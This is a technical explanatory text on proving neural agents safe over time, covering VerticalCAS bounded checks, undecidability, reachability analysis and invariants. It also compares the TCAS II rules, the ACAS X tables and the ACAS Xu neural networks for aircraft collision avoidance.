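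## Can a neural agent's behaviour over time be proved safe?

An agent can make the right decision at every step that a proof covers and still crash. A short proof shows that the two-unit network from the previous section brakes at every distance from 2 to 5 metres. Suppose the network drives a car at 8 metres per second, decides every half second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 6.1 metres from an obstacle its score is 0, so the car holds its speed and covers another 4 metres. At 2.1 metres the network brakes, as proved, but the car needs 6.4 metres to stop.

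The requirement in that proof ignored speed, but the condition that Prebet and colleagues proved for their written rule includes it. A network that brakes whenever this condition fails is safe for the whole trip, provided the cars behave as the model describes. A tool then only has to check single decisions, because people have already proved that such decisions keep the car safe over time. For most agents nobody has found such a condition, so the tool has to track how each decision changes the situation in which the network makes the next one.

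### A copy of the network for every step

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an agent can be in an unsafe state after k steps. The tool creates variables for the states s₀ to sₖ and the actions a₀ to aₖ₋₁, then asks a solver for values that satisfy

- s₀ ∈ *I*, so the run starts in an allowed state;
- aᵢ = π(sᵢ) for each i from 0 to k − 1, so the network chooses every action;
- sᵢ₊₁ ∈ *t*(sᵢ, aᵢ) for each i from 0 to k − 1, so the environment responds as modelled;
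- sₖ is unsafe.

The network's constraints appear k times, because a unit that is on at one step may be off at the next. The environment's constraints also appear k times, and they must be piecewise linear so that a MILP solver can handle them. A solution is a complete run that is unsafe at step k. If there is no solution, no such run exists, even if *I* contains infinitely many starting states.

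*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot once a second on whether to climb or descend. VerticalCAS consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice. Each network has three inputs, five hidden layers of 20 units, and nine outputs. Each extra second of behaviour to be checked added about 3,600 constraints and 3,000 variables, so checking six seconds involved around 21,000 constraints.

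In this model, the networks are the agent and the pilot is part of the environment. A pilot who isn't yet following the advice can respond with any of three accelerations, so after k seconds there are up to 3ᵏ sequences of responses. A tool can put them all into one large problem, with extra variables that select the response at each step, or solve a separate, smaller problem for each sequence.

### An aircraft that levels out too late

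In the encounter they tested, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft that is flying level 129 to 133 feet below it. The two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds, and the previous advice was "clear of conflict". The requirement is that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds.

Let h be the other aircraft's height relative to the pilot's, v the pilot's vertical speed and a the acceleration. Each second,

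h becomes h − v − a/2

v becomes v + a

For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a run that breaks the requirement at the third second. The networks advise the pilot to climb at every step, and the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, 8.05 feet per second squared. Starting from 129 feet, the nearest position allowed, the run goes as follows:

| Time (s) | Relative height h (ft) | Vertical speed v (ft/s) |
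|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129 | −22.5 |
| 1 | −110.525 | −14.45 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −6.4 |
| 3 | −97.725 | 1.65 |

Akintunde and colleagues print the final height as −97.719, a difference of less than a tenth of an inch. They also list the advice in feet per second, so "climb at least 1500" would mean over 1,000 miles an hour. The intended unit must be feet per minute, and 1500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. The error doesn't affect this run, because the aircraft reaches neither speed.

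The failure occurs because the aircraft takes almost three seconds to stop descending, even though "climb" looks like sensible advice in each row of the table. A pilot who accelerated at one-third g from the same start would have stayed more than 105 feet away, so a test with such a pilot would have missed the failure.

The failure is also less serious than it sounds. By the researchers' definition, a near mid-air collision also requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally, and they are still 22 seconds from losing horizontal separation. If the pilot keeps climbing, the vertical gap is back above 100 feet one second later.

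A proof that the requirement holds for one value of k does not show that it holds for others. At a descent of 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft can be too close from seconds 2 to 5, but the requirement holds again at second 6, so an engineer who checked only k = 6 would miss the violation.

The solving times for a descent of 19.5 feet per second, where the aircraft stays safe throughout, show how quickly the work grows:

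| Seconds covered | Response sequences | Separate problems, eight at a time | Separate problems, one at a time | One combined problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 9 | 2.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.4 s |
| 3 | 27 | 10.7 s | 26.1 s | 23.3 s |
| 4 | 81 | 39.6 s | 109.9 s | over 2 h |
| 5 | 243 | 145.6 s | 433.5 s | over 2 h |
| 6 | 729 | 797.4 s | 2,174 s | over 2 h |

Finding a failure is much quicker than proving safety, because the tool can stop at the first failure. At a descent rate of 28.5 feet per second, it took under 4 seconds to find one in the fifth second of the encounter. A proof has to rule out every sequence, and the full 25-second encounter has 847 billion of them.

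Tighter bounds on the variables can change which method is fastest. A later version of the tool, VenMAS, tracks the range of every quantity more tightly and discards many sequences without calling the solver. It covered ten seconds of VerticalCAS, and the single combined problem, previously the slowest method, was usually the fastest. On FrozenLake, the separate problems remained faster for longer runs. An engineer therefore cannot assume that any one method will be fastest for a new agent.

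### What no tool can promise

All of these questions covered a fixed number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues proved that the general problem is undecidable when the number of steps isn't fixed. This means no algorithm can take any neural agent, any piecewise-linear environment and any claim of the form "the system eventually reaches a state of a given kind", and always correctly determine whether the claim is true.

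The proof builds a system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The symbols are 0, 1 and 2. The system's state records the machine's internal state, the symbol under the machine's head, and two numbers whose decimal digits list the symbols to the left and right of the head, nearest first.

Suppose part of the tape reads 1 2 [1] 0 2, with the head on the bracketed symbol and blanks (zeros) everywhere else. The left-hand number is 0.21 and the right-hand number is 0.02. The machine now writes a 2 and moves right:

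1. The new left-hand number is (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221.
2. Multiplying the right-hand number by 10 gives 0.2. Its whole part, 0, is the symbol now under the head.
3. What remains, 0.2, is the new right-hand number.

The tape now reads 1 2 2 [0] 2, as it should. Each move needs only a little arithmetic, but the numbers can encode a tape of any length. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a system eventually reaches the "halted" state could also decide whether any given program ever stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

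Hosseini and colleagues dispute the second step. Taking the whole part of a number involves a jump, for example from 0 to 1 as the number reaches 1, and a ReLU network's output can't jump. The construction still works, because the network doesn't have to find the whole part of every number, only of those the tape can produce. The tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so after multiplication by 10 the number lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. A ReLU network can be flat on each of these ranges and rise in the gaps between them. Hosseini and colleagues reach the same conclusion by another route, using earlier results that networks with memory can imitate Turing machines.

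In practice, undecidability means that a general-purpose tool will sometimes have to answer "unknown" or run forever.

The same theorem can also apply to hand-programmed agents. In one version of the construction, the agent always takes the same action and the environment does all the computing, so the agent could be a one-line program. The theorem did not apply to the programmed agents checked with AJPF because they had finitely many states. A neural agent on a real computer also has finitely many states, since its numbers have a fixed number of digits, but this helps little in practice because even two 32-bit numbers, one for distance and one for speed, have about 18 billion billion combinations.

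For a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can in principle always decide whether the agent stays safe. Akintunde and colleagues show that proving bounded safety ("no run is unsafe within k steps") is coNP-complete. This is essentially as hard as verifying a single decision, but the hint for checking a failure now consists of a starting state and the environment's response at each step. The problem is also larger, because ten steps of a network with 100 hidden units involve ten copies of each unit, or 1,000 in all, and each copy may be on or off.

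Some requirements mix "on every run" with "on some run". For example, an engineer might require that whatever the pilot does in the first two seconds, some response over the next three still restores 100 feet of separation. A single run can't refute this requirement, because refuting it means showing that, after some particular pilot actions in the first two seconds, all 27 ways of continuing fail.

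Akintunde and colleagues proved that the general problem of verifying such requirements is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time, such as working out who wins certain two-player games. They also proved that it lies in coNEXPTIME, meaning roughly that every violated requirement has a refutation that takes at most exponential time to check. The exact difficulty could be anywhere between these limits. In practice, the constraints may grow exponentially with the number of steps, so engineers have good reason to express a requirement as plain bounded safety when they can.

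### Following a set of states

Other tools are faster but less exact. They start with the set of all initial states, calculate a set that contains every state possible after one step, and repeat. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the agent is safe for the number of steps calculated. Hosseini and colleagues cite several tools of this kind, including NNV, ReachNN* and Verisig 2.0.

The calculated sets are over-approximations, and their errors can feed on themselves. Suppose a lane-keeping agent starts up to 1 metre to the right of the centre line and corrects half of its offset at each step. The true offset therefore halves every time. A tool that stores only a range for each quantity would see an offset between 0 and 1 and a correction between 0 and 0.5, and would conclude that the next offset lies between 0 − 0.5 and 1 − 0:

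| Step | True offset (m) | Calculated range (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | −1 to 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.125 | −1.625 to 1.75 |

The car is settling onto the centre line, but the calculated range grows by half at each step. If the lane edge is 1.5 metres away, the tool can't prove that the car stays in its lane for even three steps.

The calculation ignored the fact that a large correction happens only when the offset is large. Better tools keep track of this connection. Verisig 2.0, for example, uses Taylor models, which describe each quantity as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small error range. In the lane example, such a tool would keep the formula "offset minus half the offset" and get the true range. For a large network and complicated physics, the formulas become approximate, so the ranges still tend to widen over time.

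If an approximate set of the states an agent can reach includes an unsafe state, the engineer still doesn't know whether the agent can actually reach it. An exact method such as MILP returns a run that reaches the unsafe state, if one exists.

### Agents with memory

The VerticalCAS networks carry almost nothing from one step to the next except their last piece of advice. A recurrent network also has a memory, which becomes part of the state of the whole system.

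Hosseini and colleagues give a small example. The network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and has a memory z that starts at 0. At each step,

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z)

The requirement is that z is at most 2 after three steps. Bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 2 for y₂, so the upper bound on y₁ − y₂ is 1. The upper bound on z therefore rises to 1, then 2, then 3, and the proof fails at the third step.

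In fact z always stays at 0. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁. Otherwise y₁ is 0 and the difference is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither can be positive, so nothing is ever added to the memory. The bound of 1 combined the largest y₁ with the smallest y₂, which occur at different inputs. This error then accumulated in the memory.

An exact encoding avoids this problem. The constraints for each step refer to the memory variable from the previous step, so each step adds the same number of variables. If the encoding recomputed the whole memory from the beginning at each step, ten steps would need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of the memory calculation instead of ten.

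The two approaches also work well together. Bound propagation shows immediately that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ is always on and the solver needs no on/off variable for it. Hosseini and colleagues first try bound propagation alone. If that fails, they use its results to remove as many of these variables as possible from the exact solver's problem.

### Proofs without a time limit

A finite calculation can sometimes prove that an agent will always be safe. A tool can do this by finding an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every initial state and that the system can't leave in one step. If every state in the set is safe, the agent stays safe forever.

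In the recurrent example, the set "z = 0" is an inductive invariant. The memory starts at 0, and if it is 0 now, it is 0 at the next step. Reasoning about one step therefore proves the requirement for every step.

The safety requirement itself is often not an invariant. Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, decides what to do every half second, and must keep its distance to an obstacle above zero. A car 1 metre from the obstacle at 20 metres per second meets this requirement but is about to violate it. "The distance is greater than the stopping distance" is an invariant if the car holds its speed only when it has room for another half second of travel on top of its stopping distance, and otherwise brakes fully. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop, so with 60 metres to go it has 20 to spare. Holding speed for half a second uses 10 of those, and full braking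 uses none.

An engineer who writes a braking rule usually has something like the stopping distance in mind, so the invariant comes with the rule. A trained network comes with no such statement, and the tool has to search for one. Hosseini and colleagues try two ways:

- Collect the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If a step produces only states that are already in the collection, the collection is an invariant.
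- Start from every conceivable state, and check whether the system is bound to be safe after some number of steps wherever it began. The tool then only has to check the steps before that from the real initial states.

Either search can go on without success, as undecidability implies some searches must.

To refute the claim that an agent *eventually* reaches a goal, a tool can look for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. If the environment can respond in the same way again, the run can repeat the loop forever. The agent's memory must also return to its earlier value. For example, an agent that waits at a junction while counting to ten stays in the same place, but it isn't stuck, because its count changes at each step.

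Hosseini and colleagues define a lasso in their text as a run that visits the same state twice, and a correct search has to check for that. The algorithm they print checks a weaker condition. It reports a lasso if the set of states possible at one time overlaps the set possible at another. Suppose a car can start anywhere from 10 to 20 metres from a stop line and moves 1 metre closer at each step. It may be at 15 metres at the start, or after one step if it began at 16. The sets overlap, so the algorithm would report that the car may never arrive, although every run reaches the line within 20 steps.

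These methods complement one another:

| Claim | One way to prove it | One way to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is always safe | Find an inductive invariant of safe states | Find a finite run that becomes unsafe |
| The agent eventually reaches the goal | Show that every run reaches it within some fixed k | Find a lasso that avoids the goal |

### How far the methods reach

Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on small control problems common in reinforcement-learning research, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per question. In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. They asked whether the pole always stays within a given angle while the cart stays near the centre, for angles of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees. A network with two recurrent layers of 16 units passed at all four angles, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. A network with one such layer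 failed at all four, and each check took less than 3 seconds.

A network with one layer of 32 units was much harder to check. The tool proved the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on the 6-degree and 18-degree limits. A pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6 and 18, so an engineer can infer the two looser limits from the first proof.

The printed formula also limits the pole's lean in only one direction, and the starting angle given for a vertical pole lies outside the permitted range. These are probably mistakes in the write-up, but if the formula in the code had the same one-sided limit, a pole that fell the other way would satisfy it.

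A second problem is to determine whether the agent eventually swings a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. Bound propagation alone settled none of the twelve cases. For the network with two layers of 10 units, the exact search ran out of time in three of four cases. If the code follows the printed lasso algorithm, someone should replay any refutation it produced, because that algorithm can go wrong when the starting positions span a range.

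For a lunar lander in uncertain wind, the researchers compared their method with two earlier ones on a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The question was whether the lander's tilt stays below 6 degrees at a given step:

| Step | Akintunde, Kevorchian and others, 2019 | Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023 | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 413.8 s | 25.6 s | 0.2 s |
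| 5 | 8,648.9 s | 77.7 s | 50.4 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392.0 s | 396.2 s |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the new method as up to an order of magnitude faster than the 2023 method. The speedup is far larger than that when bound propagation alone is sufficient, which is the case only in the first few steps. At step 10, the new method is 3.5 to 4 times faster, depending on the angle.

They also tested groups of two and four agents that have to reach landmarks. The solving time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, up to the maximum of nine. They report that one agent always reaches a landmark and stays there, but doesn't always keep returning to one. With the time limits they used, these results contradict each other, because an agent that stays at a landmark has also returned to it. The most likely explanation is that they swapped two labels.

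Exact methods can handle networks with tens or hundreds of units for around ten steps, which is half a second for a car that decides every 0.05 seconds. Guarantees over longer periods depend on finding an invariant. In the Cart Pole results, that search took seconds for one network and failed for another of similar size.

### The environment in the proof and the real one

All these proofs assume that the transition function *t* includes everything the real environment can do. For example, in the VerticalCAS result for a descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stays more than 100 feet from the other one whichever acceleration the pilot chooses, but the model assumes that the pilot always responds at once. If the pilot instead waits one second and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity, a starting gap of 129 feet shrinks to 109.5 feet after the delay and 86.6 feet two seconds later.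 Accelerating at a third of gravity after the same delay would also let the gap fall below 100 feet.

A real pilot can also choose accelerations between the three in the model. A counterexample that uses one of the three could still happen, but a proof doesn't strictly cover the accelerations in between, where the networks might give different advice.

Checking only at whole seconds can also miss moments when the aircraft is too close. If the aircraft starts 131.35 feet away, descends at 22.5 feet per second and pulls up at a quarter of gravity, it is more than 100 feet away at every whole second, but the distance falls to 99.9 feet between seconds 2 and 3. An engineer could allow for this by requiring a larger distance, such as 105 feet, at each whole second.

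Physics causes a similar problem, because Cart Pole, the pendulum and the lander all involve sines and cosines, which a MILP solver can't represent exactly. Hosseini and colleagues replaced them with piecewise-linear approximations, which they note can be as precise as anyone likes. But a small error at each step can build up, so a proof that the approximate pole never falls doesn't by itself show that the real one never will. A safer approach is to let *t* return a range of next states wide enough to contain the true one. The proof then covers the real equations, though the wider ranges make a proof harder to find.

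An engineer can add possibilities to any of these models, such as a pilot who does nothing for a second. With four possible responses each second instead of three, there are 4,096 sequences over six seconds instead of 729. Adding too many possibilities makes the requirement impossible to meet, since no advice can help a pilot who never follows it. Deciding how slow a pilot the system should tolerate requires evidence about pilots.

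Dennis and colleagues avoided such decisions for their cruise control by proving a claim about its beliefs alone. This can't be done for a neural agent, so a claim about its behaviour over time has to include the environment.

Engineers have good equations for how an aircraft or a cart on a track moves. An agent built on a language model may act on a file system, a website or a person who reads its emails, and nobody has a complete transition function for these. Even a verification tool that could handle billions of weights would therefore lack the environment model it needs to analyse the agent's behaviour over time.

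## How did one aircraft controller fare as rules, as a table and as neural networks?

Aircraft collision avoidance comes closest to a controlled comparison between programmed and neural agents, because engineers have built it in three forms. TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System on today's airliners, follows rules that people wrote. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed it, looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated. Researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the table of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft.

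All three read the position and movement of a nearby aircraft and advise a manoeuvre to prevent a near mid-air collision (within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally). They aren't exactly comparable, because TCAS II and the airliner version of ACAS X advise pilots to climb or descend, while the ACAS Xu networks advise turns.

### TCAS II: a rule that blocked the right advice

Since the end of 1993, the FAA has required TCAS II on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. Chludzinski (1999) reports that version 7 of the system made more than 300 separate changes. One of them let the system reverse its advice, for example from "descend" to "climb", when both aircraft carried TCAS and the first advice had stopped working. MIT Lincoln Laboratory examined about two million simulated encounters, partly to study this reversal logic.

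A flaw remained. In early 2000, European analysts found it in realistic encounters where one pilot obeys air traffic control instead of TCAS. Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, and Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, trace it to particular rules. In simplified form, an aircraft could start a reversal from "descend" to "climb" only if:

```
own aircraft has the lower transponder address
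and own aircraft is at least 100 ft above the other
and "descend" would fail even if own pilot obeyed it
```

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height. TCAS tells one to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller has told the first pilot to descend, and the pilot does. Both aircraft descend at similar speeds, so their heights stay within 100 feet of each other and the second condition blocks the reversal. In one simulated encounter, the height gap reached 100 feet two seconds after the aircraft had passed their closest point. The third condition is also a problem, because the first aircraft's system keeps predicting that "climb" will work although its pilot isn't climbing.

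On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided over Überlingen in Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend, and seven seconds later TCAS told it to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both descended and collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS advice. Chabert reports that TCAS operated according to its specification but never reversed its advice. The analysts had drafted a repair in 2000, which Chabert says could have helped by making a reversal possible.

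Zeitlin and colleagues estimate how often the flaw mattered. One airline had two such events in about 420,000 flight hours over 14 months, a rate of 4.7 per million hours. If an estimated 0.46 per cent of such events end in a collision, Europe could expect about one collision every four years. The estimate rests on only two events, and the upper end of the 95 per cent range for their frequency is 30 times the lower end.

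The final repair dealt with each condition separately:

- If the pilot isn't obeying the advice, the system makes its predictions from the aircraft's actual vertical speed.
- The 100-foot condition is looser.
- The address condition stays, because changing it could cause problems with older systems on other aircraft. Instead, the new logic also checks the predicted vertical gap at the closest point. This tends to be small on both aircraft, so the one allowed to start a reversal can usually detect the problem.

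The 2000 draft worked in only half of the cases because it lacked a way around the address condition.

Reviewers then read the proposed change by hand and found a few significant logical errors. They also traced the change's connections to the rest of the program and confirmed that it could affect other functions only through the reversal logic. Retrained networks lack this kind of argument, as discussed in an earlier section.

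In simulations by two teams, the repair made near collisions less likely when one pilot ignores the advice. Both measured the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. The repair lowered this ratio from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent in a European team's simulations and from 42.2 to 32.0 per cent in Lincoln Laboratory's. Both teams used an international standard model of encounters, so the gap between their figures shows how much such results depend on the rest of the set-up.

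Chabert's simulations of the repair had found no new near collisions, but Lincoln Laboratory later found that if every pilot obeyed, the new logic would cause about one per 10 billion flight hours that the old logic would have avoided. The repair is worthwhile when fewer than about 99 per cent of pilots obey. Radar recordings around Boston suggest that far fewer do, since most pilots there failed to respond promptly and correctly.

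The repair took years to introduce, even though the rules were readable. EUROCONTROL's pilot briefing *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) described it as still to come, twelve years after the analysts found the flaw.

### ACAS X: advice from a calculated table

For ACAS X, engineers wrote a model of how encounters unfold and gave each outcome a score. A computer then calculated the best advice for each situation. A near collision carries a large penalty, and each piece of advice carries a small one because pilots won't accept a system that constantly interrupts them (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*).

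In a made-up example, a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and giving advice carries a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near collision is 1 in 1,000 without advice and 1 in 100,000 with it, giving no advice scores −10 and giving advice scores −1.1, so the system gives advice. If the chance without advice were only 1 in 20,000, giving no advice would score −0.5 and the system would give none. The system therefore allows some risk by design, and how much depends on the penalties.

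Advice can also change later in the encounter, so the computer works backwards from the end, using

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score of advice a in situation s, r is the immediate penalty, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum is over all next situations, and the maximum is over the advice available in each. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest table entries and picks the advice with the highest score, apart from some extra heuristics.

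Each number in the table is the score of one action in one identifiable situation. The computer calculated these scores by solving a model, so the table differs from both hand-written rules, where an engineer decides when the system should say "climb", and a neural network, whose weights are fitted to examples. Unlike a change to a weight, an edit to one entry affects the advice only in the situations around it. But nobody can review the whole table by reading it, because its entries define 29,212,664 regions in a five-dimensional space.

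That size also ruled out a direct proof. Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out when each piece of advice is safe with KeYmaera X, the tool Prebet and colleagues used to prove their braking rule. They then compared the results with the table's advice.

A simple case shows what they calculate. Two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same height, and the advice to one pilot is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Accelerating upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches that speed in 3.1 seconds, 39 feet higher than it started. After t seconds it has therefore climbed

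25t − 39 feet

which passes 100 feet at about 5.6 seconds. The advice is safe if the aircraft are at least that far from coming within 500 feet horizontally. For a pilot who takes five seconds to react, the longest delay the model allows for this advice, the limit is 10.6 seconds. If the table gave the advice with eight seconds left, this pilot would have climbed only 36 feet in time.

Jeannin and colleagues found cases where advice from a development version of ACAS X conflicts with their safety theorem, meaning that a pilot could obey the advice and still have a near collision. The advice wasn't necessarily bad in these cases, since it may already have been too late for any advice to be safe.

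Some advice is also acceptable only because the system can correct it later. If the other aircraft is 50 feet above and both are level, a pilot can obey "do not climb" by staying level, which isn't safe. The advice may still be reasonable if there is time to follow it with "descend". Jeannin and colleagues extended their regions to cover such cases, and report that the extension exposed further unexpected behaviour.

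The theorem holds for any values of the speeds, delays and accelerations in its formulas, so engineers who recalculate the table can reuse the theorem and only have to repeat the comparison. It assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant vertical speed, so it doesn't cover encounters in which both aircraft manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) continues this work with hybrid games, which model continuous motion together with choices by opposing players.

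### ACAS Xu: 45 networks in place of the table

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and colleagues (2018) trained networks to approximate such tables and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. Which advice scores best matters most, so they used a training penalty designed to preserve the ranking as well as the scores. They report that the network improved safety and efficiency in simulation. Katz and colleagues suggest that one reason a network can outperform the table it was trained to approximate is that its output is continuous while the table is discrete.

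The version that researchers usually study has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong left and right turns. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants. All 45 have about 600,000, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each, consistent with the figure of under 3 megabytes from Katz and colleagues.

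Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, whose method an earlier section described, to check ten requirements on single decisions. The results include:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (low scores are good) | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 4.6 days |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 h |
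| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 42 for each | All proved | 11.3 h |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 h |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| If it is large and the last advice was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 h |

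Reluplex proved three more requirements, each on one network, in a total of 83 hours. Rounding errors could in principle have affected any of the proofs, because Reluplex monitored these errors but didn't rule them out.

The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the requirement hadn't allowed for this. Requirements can also change when people restate them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes the second requirement as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the *best* advice, which is a very different requirement.

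The violation in the last row was a real fault. The counterexample was an input where the network disagreed with the table, and it confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues say retraining would address it.

### Collisions that the single-decision proofs missed

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checks whether the advice prevents collisions by analysing the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. It makes the task easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at a constant speed.

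They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then searched backwards from every near collision:

1. Divide the near-collision states into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid points there, and keep those where the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
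4. Repeat. If no states remain, that set is unreachable. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where every encounter starts, there is a path to a collision.

The search only has to run the networks, so it works for a network of any size or design with few inputs. It usually found a collision path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the original networks from the same starting points without rounding, and those runs also ended in near collisions.

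In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. The other aircraft was then passing directly behind, so its angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different numbers as inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. If so, the fault lies partly in how engineers represented the angle, and a different representation might remove it.

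Bak and Tran did prove safety for narrower conditions, but only when the networks' inputs are rounded, so the proofs don't cover the original networks. One proof, which took 32 minutes, applies when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles an hour, faster than an airliner cruises). They also proved safety for one pair of fixed lower speeds. At 964 feet per second, the original networks can still steer the aircraft into a collision.

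Random testing would have missed most of this. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near collisions on average. When their vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

The failures don't contradict the good simulation results from Julian and colleagues, because a system can reduce collisions overall and still cause some. TCAS II, for example, causes some near collisions that wouldn't have happened without it. The failures also don't show that the networks are worse than the table, because Bak and Tran didn't check the table's advice in the same encounters. The networks may have copied some of the faults from the table.

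### Keeping the table where the network disagrees

Engineers can also combine the two. A mixed design uses the network where a proof shows that it agrees with the table, and the table everywhere else:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small boxes, and list the advice that the table can give in each.
2. For each box, ask a verification tool whether the network can give any advice that isn't on the list.
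3. If the tool proves that it can't, delete that part of the table. If the tool finds a disagreement or runs out of time, keep it.
4. In flight, use the table in the boxes where it remains and the network in the others.

A time-out then increases memory use but doesn't reduce safety, which suits tools that may not return an answer. If 5 per cent of a 2-gigabyte table remained, the system would need about 100 megabytes plus the networks, and would still be nearly 20 times smaller than the table alone. The remaining boxes would probably lie mostly where the best advice changes from one manoeuvre to another, since small errors matter most there. The combined system would also keep any faults in the table, because a network can agree with the table and still fail to prevent a collision.

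*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies safety nets as a way to certify neural networks and uses two open-source networks based on early ACAS X prototypes as its test case.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the table without a network. It turns the table into a diagram of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once and gives exactly the same advice. Engineers can write a requirement in the same form, and a short calculation then either proves that the diagram meets it or produces a precise counterexample. If the diagrams are small enough for aircraft hardware, they remove the main reason for using networks.

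Boniol and colleagues write that ACAS Xu relies on large certified tables in operation. The neural networks remain a research subject. The questions in the 2026 competition run by Ladner and colleagues still concern single decisions, not the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

### The three forms side by side

| | Rules (TCAS II) | Tables (ACAS X and ACAS Xu) | Networks (ACAS Xu research) |
|---|---|---|---|
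| Memory | Already runs on airliners | Over 2 GB for ACAS Xu | Under 3 MB |
| What people can read | Each condition | The model, the penalties and any single entry | The inputs, the outputs and unlabelled weights |
| Repair | Edit a condition and trace what depends on it | Change the model or penalties and recalculate, or edit entries | Retrain and check again |
| Strongest evidence | Simulations, code review and experience in service | Proof of when advice is safe, compared with the table's advice | Proofs about single decisions, and proofs over time for rounded inputs in limited conditions |

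The networks' only clear advantage is that they use less memory. Researchers can recover some readability, but in an awkward form. For example, *Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules for each piece of advice from one of the networks, but the rules' conditions refer to the values of hidden units instead of distances and angles.

The rules were the easiest to repair but did not have the strongest proofs. Nobody proved TCAS II safe as a whole, and about two million simulated encounters failed to reveal its flaw. The table is harder to read, but it came with the model and penalties used to calculate every score, and Jeannin and colleagues could compare its advice with a theorem. A calculated table may therefore support a safety argument better than a large set of hand-written rules.

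The faults are harder to compare. The TCAS II flaw appears when a pilot disobeys, while Bak and Tran assumed perfect obedience. Airline service also exposed faults in TCAS II, but the networks have not had years of such service to expose any faults they may have.

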